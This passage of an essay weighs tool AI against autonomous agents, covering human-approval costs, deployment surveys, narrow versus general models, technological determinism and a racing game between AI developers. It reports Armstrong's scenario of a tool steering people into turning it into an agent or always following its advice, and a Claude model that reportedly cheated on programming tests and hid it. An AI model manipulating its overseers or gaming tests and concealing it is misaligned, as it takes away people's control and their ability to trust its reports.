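His economic argument starts from the idea that customers want results, which an agent delivers, while a tool leaves them with work to do. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination and would happily get there without driving. An investor wants a profit, and even excellent advice about a share price is of little use when the price will change within microseconds.

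The next part of the argument is about speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions. Even an infinitely fast program could then only double the overall speed, and a rival firm that removed the person would not have this limit.

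People also contribute less as the machine improves. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people use chess programs while playing. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Players later left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess suits his argument unusually well, as Kapoor and Narayanan also recognise. A chess program has complete information about the board, whereas a doctor who checks a program's advice may know something about the patient that the program lacks.

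Removing people from decisions also has drawbacks. Gwern thinks that no profitable high-speed trading firm can involve many people in its decisions, and that this helps explain the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital. When a trading program goes wrong, the staff may not understand the problem until losses have mounted.

### What approval costs

A simple case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 steps of 2 seconds each to finish a task, and that a person needs 30 seconds to approve a step. If *f* is the fraction of steps that need approval, *h* the time a person takes to approve one and *a* the time the agent takes for one, then:

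slowdown = 1 + *f* × *h*/*a*

| Steps that a person approves | Total time | Compared with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 38 minutes | 1.15 times as long |
| 100 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 2.5 times as long |
| All 1,000 | 8 hours 53 minutes | 16 times as long |

Approving every step turns a half-hour job into a full working day. Making the agent faster hardly helps, because approvals take up nearly all the time. Even at 0.2 seconds per step, the job would still take 8 hours 23 minutes. Approving only ten critical steps adds five minutes, so the economic argument against approval applies mostly to approving every step.

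*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends this kind of selective approval. It would have developers and users choose the points at which a human must decide, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. It would also let them relax these requirements for agents that prove reliable. That is sensible engineering, but it would also gradually turn a reliable tool into an agent.

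People seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The comparison is loose because most individual actions are probably harmless and deserve approval.

Selective approval works only if someone can identify the critical steps beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, points out that a person who approves a general plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person is just being notified and can no longer control the action.

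Human approval may also become less careful over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them. They connect this to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate supervisors and maintain their skills. These measures take time, so a company under competitive pressure might keep the approval button and skip them.

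### The technical case for agents

Gwern also thinks agents will be better than tools even at work that seems to require no action, such as classifying pictures.

Gwern offers a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it performs like a tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares ideal systems, so a company that compares two real products may well find that the tool works better. The proof doesn't address which one is safer.

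His main argument is that a system learns better when it can choose what to compute, what to study and what to try. A model can concentrate on the most relevant parts of a picture and spend longer on a difficult one. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat photo than from another dog photo, so it learns faster if it can select one. Automatic search can also choose design settings that engineers would otherwise adjust by hand.

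A program that can choose its training examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose that all numbers below an unknown threshold belong to one group and all those above it to another, and a program has to locate the threshold to within an error of ε. With random examples, the number it needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If it can choose which number to have labeled next, it can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) examples. For an error of one part in a thousand, that means about 10 examples instead of something like 1,000. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind for a toy problem, and few practical problems are so simple.

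Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip an object, so a recording of its movements would contain almost no successes. A robot that repeatedly tries the movement most likely to work, based on its results so far, learns much faster. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

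These examples support Gwern's claim about learning, but they don't show that the finished product has to act without approval. When a model decides which part of a picture to examine, the choice affects nothing outside the computer, so nobody needs to approve it. AlphaGo chose its own moves in millions of practice games, yet Aguirre lists it among the least troublesome kinds of AI because it can only play Go. A developer can therefore train a system by letting it act and still sell the result as a tool. The claim is stronger for systems that have to keep learning from the real world after release.

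Gwern concedes that systems that choose their own actions are harder to build, need more computation to train and sometimes need more data. He calls reinforcement learning, the usual method of training by trial and reward, a "terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. He also directs readers to the report in which Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

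So far the leading laboratories have behaved more as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the commercial reason that users want agents and investors are excited about them. They add that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, even when developers don't intend it, because longer tasks require more initiative. Their examples include a Claude model that cheated on programming tests and, according to users, sometimes hid it. Such cases show that developers don't fully control what training produces, but they are weaker evidence that a model has lasting goals of its own.

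### Armstrong's argument about plans

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, describes a different route from tool to agent in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, one of those resources is the AI itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone else who could carry out the plan. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI does.

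The tool does not have to state the plan openly. It could recommend something complicated that has the same effect, such as copying its software into the design of an agent. It could also get people to consult it constantly and always follow its advice, so that it made the decisions even though they still took every action.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a tool with a limited task would do the task and stop, so it would have no reason to create an agent that never stopped. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan that would turn it into an agent. Both points are fair. Armstrong's argument holds only if the tool considers plans that change the tool itself, which a program that searches only a road map will never do. Somebody must also carry out the plan, and that person could refuse unless, as Yudkowsky warned Karnofsky, the plan was too clever for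 them to judge.

Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That question describes the recent history of coding assistants better than Armstrong's scenario does. Developers didn't need an AI's suggestion to let the assistants edit files, then run programs and then work unattended.

Even Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, has drifted in this direction. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow its routes that it changes the traffic, and the resulting data goes back to Google. He also assumes that the company constantly tests changes to see which ones increase use. The software still only displays a route, but together with Google and millions of drivers it forms a control loop that acts on the world, observes the effect and adjusts, with no single person in charge of the traffic.

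### How much autonomy people give deployed systems

Some companies are getting rid of approval, but surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that many others have kept it, which is unexpected if approval is so expensive.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the makers of 86 agents that were in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, deliberately giving up some capability to keep their agents controllable and reliable.

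The study also weakens the argument from speed. About two thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, since they mostly did background work such as preparing requests for insurance approval. The teams interviewed reported that such agents worked ten times faster than people. A trading firm may lose heavily by being a second late, but few other businesses compete on such small differences in speed. Even so, among practitioners who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent to ordinary software or human labour. The sample probably leans towards successful projects, because many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks.

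Programmers have gone further in letting agents work unsupervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. The longest 0.1% of unattended stretches nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling slightly. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

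Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Many had evidently switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This takes much less effort, but it works only if the person notices a mistake before it does lasting harm.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), so people supervised less where mistakes were probably harder to spot. These figures come from one company, which used its own model to classify the actions without full information about what customers did with the results.

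By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with approval requests switched off. In August, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans from asking users to approve each action to using an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Gwern predicted this change, in which software replaces the person who slows the process down. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

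Elsewhere, companies were more cautious. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not take action. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The survey found that use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

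Some companies moved back towards human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of them let agents change live systems without human review or were preparing to. In August the figure was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human review had risen from 20% to 42%. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two surveys reached different groups of volunteers, with 140 people in the second. But the respondents had good reason to be careful, since 61% of those whose organisations tested AI before release had seen a feature or agent pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

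It is unclear how long this caution will last. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could endure as a deliberate design principle. But their respondents named reliability as their main difficulty, and that reason for caution weakens as agents improve. Companies that keep people involved because someone has to answer for decisions will still have that reason even with better software.

### What narrow tools can do

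Pressure towards generality is weaker if narrow tools can do most of what people want. Aguirre's claim that people would lose "surprisingly little" without AGI relies partly on this. In Keep The Future Human, he points out that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow and need little computation. He estimates that training AlphaFold took one hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on his figure for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the European Commission's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, AlphaFold used only one-fiftieth of the threshold amount.

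Hurricane forecasting is a more recent success. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a specialised model in *Nature* and released it for anyone to use. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says that it can give an extra day of warning. In an independent assessment, Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that in the season up to early September the model had predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

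In October, most conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The National Hurricane Center has used the model in its forecasts since 2025, so people still decide what warning to give. Waiting for their approval does little harm here, because a forecaster has hours to consider a storm that is days away.

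Hurricane forecasting and protein structure prediction each pose one kind of question repeatedly, with answers that scientists can eventually check. Each also has a large record of past cases, which scientists collected over decades. A low compute bill doesn't include the cost of collecting those records, and most jobs have nothing comparable.

Aguirre himself gives driving as an example of a seemingly narrow task where a narrow system is at a disadvantage. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, but a car that is safe enough for the public has to cope with rare situations, which requires broad knowledge of how the world works.

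Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern quotes, makes the more general objection that an economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for all of them. Some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the project was finished. Software that can learn a new task by itself has a great advantage in such an economy, even if a specialised program would do any one task better.

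### General models in specialised fields

General models are now being used in AlphaFold's field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's general models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using specialised biology models to generate the designs.

In the first laboratory test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. The protein company Onava made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound to the right target. The number of successful designs ranged from 18 for one target to one for another, as the Japanese site oaoage reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which designs to make.

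The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compared the result with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported in their original paper. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the gap is only a rough guide. On computer tests the general models did better:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
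|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, tested in the laboratory | 10.9%, with help from specialised models | RFdiffusion: 19% in its developers' own experiment |
| Designing a protein around a fixed feature | 43.7% for an unreleased research model; GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Predicting how small molecules attach to proteins | 93% for GPT-6.2 | DiffDock-L: 50% |

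The general models remained weak at AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Oaoage also notes that the models may have memorized some of the test answers from their training data. A protein that binds to its target is still far from a medicine, because researchers have yet to test whether it is stable, effective and safe.

These results are evidence against the idea that specialised science will always need specialised AI. A company that already pays for a general model can now try it on proteins and may never buy a separate tool. But the results weaken Aguirre's position less than they first seem to, because his category of tools includes general systems that lack autonomy. People chose the targets, selected the designs and ran the laboratory, so GPT-6 was acting as a very broad tool. We can infer little from its success about whether biologists would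 gain from a system that ran the whole project without them.

Developers increasingly combine narrow and general systems. OpenAI has released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research that can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. According to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, the model beat OpenAI's general GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a test of literature review and laboratory planning. Google has put its specialised weather model into its general assistant, Gemini (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed pair a chemistry model with a general one that does the reasoning.

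Such combinations preserve the market for narrow tools, but they also give general models new abilities. An assistant with access to fifty specialised models can do much more than it could alone, although the specialised models gain no new abilities from the assistant. Drexler's collection of services might be built this way, except that a general agent rather than a person could end up choosing which service to use.

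### Which tasks favour which systems

Specialised tools work best when the question stays the same, past cases are plentiful and people can check the answers. They are also cheaper to run, which matters when a company needs millions of answers a day. Aguirre notes that developers were already moving towards smaller and more specialised models in 2025 because of high running costs.

General agents do best on tasks with many different steps that nobody can list beforehand. Programming is the clearest case. The instructions come in ordinary language, automatic tests catch many errors within seconds, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, so evidence from programmers may not apply well to hospitals or courts, where mistakes take longer to discover and are harder to undo.

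Developers don't always face pressure towards autonomy and generality at the same time. High-speed trading strongly favours autonomy, but a trading program can be built for that single task. Legal research favours a general model trained on many kinds of dispute, but a lawyer has time to check its answer before filing anything. Developers give up both narrowness and human approval only when a job is varied and waiting for people would cause large losses.

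Neither pressure leads all the way to superintelligence. A business that wants to write software more cheaply needs an agent about as good as its own programmers, and may gain nothing from a superintelligent one. Laboratories have other reasons to build more capable systems, including the hope that AI will speed up their own research.

The pressures also don't prove the start-up Mechanize's claim that agents are inevitable. Gwern compares a firm that keeps people involved with a rival that doesn't. If the law required both firms to have a person approve the same ten steps, each would lose the same five minutes and neither would gain an advantage.

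## Whether people choose the course of technology

A law that holds back every competitor assumes that people can decide which technologies to develop. The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), deny this in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

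This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that physical limits and incentives set the course of technology and leave little room for choice. Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now. They call the choice between AI tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a "false choice". In their view, someone will build the agents, so people can only decide whether to build them sooner or wait for others to do it.

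Mechanize's business is automation, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice. An engineer who thinks automation is inevitable has one less reason to turn the company down. The company's interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Luke Drago, who wrote a point-by-point reply three weeks later, has a commercial interest on the other side. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to serve individual users and, he hopes, keep them economically useful.

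In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) accepts that technology is a powerful force in history, but rejects the idea that people have no say in which technologies they get and so bear no blame for speeding up harmful ones. He names this idea after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before people were born which of them to save.

### Simultaneous inventions and isolated societies

Inventions depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this structure of dependencies the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it.

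Barnett and colleagues draw some of their evidence from inventions that different people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from chip sales that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

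Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

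Drago answers with a counterexample from the same part of the world. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but used no wheeled vehicles on them. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs. He adds that Roman builders had an exceptionally durable concrete, and that people then lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years.

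The wheel is a good counterexample to the claim that similar problems produce similar solutions, especially since Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that separate civilisations all made. But it is less useful as a guide to AI. No Mesoamerican state had a neighbour that moved its armies and goods by cart, so none was at a disadvantage without carts. AI laboratories read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, and any of them would soon notice a rival's advantage.

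Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that one inventor's refusal changes little, because if Bell had taken up another career, Gray would have introduced the telephone. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone or cheap aluminium, so these cases can't show what happens when governments, or all the people capable of inventing a technology, try to hold it back.

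### Attempts to hold technologies back

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have sometimes refused a technology. They argue that refusing is easy when a substitute works about as well, and that the true test is whether people refuse a technology that offers something unique. The table lists their cases.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | What happened, according to Barnett and colleagues |
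|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Catholic monarchies licensed printers and censored books in the 15th and 16th centuries | They failed to stop the growth of Protestantism |
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned its export in the early 19th century | Smugglers took the designs to Europe and the United States |
| Strong encryption | The United States classified it as a munition in the 1990s | The policy collapsed within five years as software spread online |
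| Nuclear power | The United States regulated it heavily | The restraint worked, because coal, gas and other sources could replace it |
| Nuclear weapons | Countries agreed to limit their spread | Many countries built them anyway, because nothing else is as powerful |
| Human cloning | Countries stopped it worldwide | The restraint has worked so far, but cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage |

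They conclude that people may delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, but can't give it up entirely. AI would bring such advantages in almost every industry, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

The British and American failures are stronger evidence against acting alone than against restraint in general. In each case, one country tried to keep something from foreigners who wanted it. The nuclear case is more mixed than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, many others could have built them and did not, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Treaties, alliances and pressure evidently kept the number down, even for the most powerful weapon available. That is encouraging for people who want to limit how many states have a technology, but it would be much less so if a single superintelligence could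 cause a catastrophe.

Drago objects that the thesis has narrowed. At first it was that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but by the end it covered only those that give a decisive advantage. He argues that even the narrower version is wrong about energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power while they were still uncompetitive, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they produced more of it, and both sources can now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Drago calls this an example of differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

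Drago's other examples are the moon landing, which governments pursued outside normal economic incentives, and modern AI. Google published the paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although he thinks secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. He believes such choices brought general AI decades closer.

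Subsidies did change which sources of energy were cheap, and when, so people altered the order of development. But the moon landing and the rise of AI are both examples of acceleration, and renewable energy gave people an alternative to coal without making them stop burning it. One willing funder is enough to speed up a technology, but stopping it requires the agreement of everyone who could develop it. Solar power also had an advantage that AI tools may lack. It gives households the same electricity as coal does, while people disagree about whether a tool can do an agent's job at all.

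### Whether any evidence could count against the thesis

Drago's most serious charge is that nobody could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. If people leave a technology undeveloped, a determinist can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. If a society does without something useful for a thousand years, the determinist can say that it would have come eventually, as the wheel did in Mexico.

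Their treatment of cloning comes close to this. They say that a generation of restraint reveals relatively little, but they don't say how many generations would reveal more. Someone could repair the thesis by identifying the decisive technologies in advance. Suppose experts agreed today that a certain technology would greatly enrich any country that adopted it, and that twenty countries could develop it. If all twenty were still refusing to do so fifty years later, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. The only such prediction Barnett and colleagues make is that AI will lead to full automation, and they give no date for it.

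The missing date matters a great deal, because delaying a technology by a month and delaying it by two centuries both "only delay the inevitable", but would lead to very different worlds. The prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence would also be a delay, since it would end once its conditions were met. Even if the outcome were inevitable, people could still try to reach it later and better prepared.

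Drago also finds it odd that a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable, and compares this to Karl Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution that he thought history guaranteed. Barnett and colleagues have a good answer, because they claim that only the destination is fixed and they want to reach it sooner. But if a few more engineers at Mechanize can bring automation forward, a few engineers who refuse can delay it. Drago argues that AI depends on unusually scarce talent, and mentions that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars and was turned down.

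Barnett and colleagues would reply that nobody should want a delay, since automation could bring great wealth and cures that extend billions of lives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a response by someone who largely agrees with technological determinism, objects that this part of their case is a paragraph and a half of possibilities without evidence. Drago points out that Barnett had earlier estimated a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that taxes, investments and charity would support people who could no longer earn a living. Whether or not that is right, it is a judgement about policy, and societies would have more time to prepare those policies if automation came later.

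### Cleaning a room

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues argue directly against tool AI by comparing two ways of cleaning rooms. One is to give a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, and the other is to build a robot that does the whole job. However good the equipment is, the first method needs a person in every room. With the second, a factory can make a thousand robots, which can clean a thousand rooms at once with no human workers. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning applies to virtually every job.

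Gwern's similar argument for agents is mainly about how people slow down decisions. Here the limit is the number of people available, and it would remain even if the human cleaner worked as fast as the robot.

Drago thinks tools that augment workers could stay competitive. He argues that people who fear losing their jobs will pay for tools that help them keep up, so the makers of these tools will have more customers than companies that sell automation to large businesses. Those extra customers could help them learn faster and cut costs sooner, as the makers of solar panels did. He also expects an AI trained on one person's data to benefit from that person's local knowledge, which an off-the-shelf model wouldn't have. For science, he recommends powerful narrow systems like AlphaFold.

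The room-cleaning comparison is convincing for customers who just want a clean room, once the robot is reliable and costs less than the cleaner. It is less convincing when customers are partly paying for a human to do the work. A patient may want a human doctor to break bad news, and a company may want a named manager to answer for a decision. Barnett and colleagues generalize from cleaning to virtually every job without considering such cases.

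One part of Drago's reply is now out of date. He wrote that augmenting workers was plainly more useful at the time, citing a description of existing agents as "slop". Coding agents have improved enormously since, and individual programmers buy them, so agents may benefit from the same fast learning he expected of tools. Drago concedes that he can't guarantee success, and warns that if enough people lose their jobs first, they won't have the money to support a market in tools.

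Drago's analogy with solar power suggests that the market alone won't be enough. Solar power needed years of subsidy before it could compete, so he asks governments, investors and donors to pay for augmenting tools now. If they did, they would be choosing a direction for AI, although the agents would still be available to anyone who preferred them.

### Competition as the limit on choice

Allan Dafoe takes a position between the view that technology develops beyond people's control and the view that people direct it. He studied technological determinism as an academic, published a paper on it in 2015, and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, he explained how the academic debate had reached a dead end.

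Some scholars of the 1960s to 1980s wrote about technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Their successors, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions developed. They found that people with different interests and ideas disagreed over designs, such as that of the bicycle, and they found no sign of technology driving itself. Many in the field consider the matter closed. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that science and technology studies has "conclusively rejected" determinism, which they define as the idea that technology alone shapes society.

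Dafoe thinks the constructivists were right about the small scale but wrong to dismiss large-scale patterns. He compares them to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves. A colleague reports that the water level everywhere follows the position of the moon, but can't explain why. The others would be mistaken to ignore this just because they had never seen the moon touch the water.

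Dafoe thinks the missing explanation is competition for wealth and military power. Groups can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else gains by using it. Once one group becomes richer or stronger with it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Technology only opens the door, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The competition doesn't have to be visible. A government can adopt a weapon because it imagines losing a war that never takes place, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

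Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. Japan had firearms at the start of this period, but the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. This protected a social order with the samurai at the top. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology altogether. That is probably too strong, since some gunsmiths kept working, but the country did fall far behind Europe in weapons.

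In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that moved against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. The Japanese had made a real choice and lived by it for two centuries, but they could do so only while foreigners left them alone. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan had so much time only because it was an island, and that a country on the plains of central Asia would have had to worry about its neighbours much sooner.

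Dafoe's theory explains most of the cases that Barnett and Drago argue about. The Maya could do without carts because no rival had them. Nobody has had a reason to abandon the shared limits on cloning. Britain's competitors gained immediately from smuggled machinery. Unlike the image of the stream, the theory also predicts that people will have more choice when competition is weaker or when all the competitors accept the same limit.

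Dafoe is less encouraging about Drago's hope of speeding up safer technologies. He thinks the idea is very important, and gives the example of the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car, but he doubts that it is often practical. Someone has to find two routes that would both work, when companies already struggle to find one, and then predict where each leads, including the kinds of effects that people have failed to foresee in the past. Dafoe suspects that many supposed missed alternatives, such as a much earlier switch to wind and solar power, were less viable than people claim. He suggests that without any special investment in AI safety, the market might have produced today's main safety methods about two years later. He still supports safety work, and wants it to concentrate on problems that companies won't have a commercial reason to solve in time.

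### A racing game

A simple game shows how competition can take away a choice that everyone would like to make. Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or to race towards superintelligence. The numbers are made up, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

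If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Neither developer is mistaken, and nobody forces either to race, yet neither can bring about the result that both prefer to a race. In Chin and colleagues' terms, A doesn't control whether a race happens, because it can't reliably prevent one by itself.

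Now suppose that both developers accept a penalty of 2 for racing, and that inspectors can verify who has raced. The payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Holding back is now better for A whether B holds back (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both hold back, neither is penalized, and each gets 3. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because racing never gains a developer more than 1 point. If inspectors catch a racer with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which is greater than 1 only if they catch more than half of all racers.

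The game assumes that somebody can impose the penalty on both sides, which is the hardest condition to meet. A government can penalize two companies in its own country, but no existing body has that power over the United States and China. The game also has only two players. With ten, nine might hold back and still face a race because of the tenth.

Real competitors also meet more than once. Suppose each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 point once, then gets 2 points instead of 3 in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one half. This could keep a truce going without any outside authority. But the truce fails if the first developer to build superintelligence gains a permanent lead, because then there is no later round in which to punish that developer.

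The payoffs also omit the danger that was the reason for holding back. Suppose that any race carries a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both developers with 0. Racing alone is then worth an average of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, less than the 3 from holding back together. But if the other developer races, racing too is worth 1.4 and holding back only 0.7. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does, so both could hold back without any penalty for racing if each trusted the other to do the same. Both must also believe that the risk is above 25%, because a developer that thinks it is lower will still race.

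Finally, the game treats each developer as a single person who gets all the benefit and all the harm. A laboratory's investors, its engineers and the people who live near its data centres may want different things, and the public isn't a player in the game.

### Critics who say that a few people steer

Some critics think the main problem is that the public is left out of the decision. They agree with Drago that the course of AI is not fixed, but add that a small number of executives and investors are choosing it, and that talk of inevitable AGI hides this.

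The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability". Companies say that if one of them doesn't build AGI, another will. This attracts investment and gives governments an excuse not to act on the harm that existing systems do. The institute adds that American governments under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have also used investment and executive powers to push American companies ahead. In this account of AI, nurses, parents and workers have no say over the technology, although they know a great deal about how it should work in hospitals, schools and workplaces.

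James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a sharper version of the case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), published in the magazine Noema. He calls the process the "manufacture of inevitability". When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean "you can't stop us". Since the middle of the 20th century, researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks such a date is useful because it is close enough to justify huge investments now and far enough away to delay accountability for them. The prediction then helps to fulfil itself, because investors put in money when AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments delay regulation to protect their own companies. Talk of an arms race with China also makes restraint look unpatriotic.

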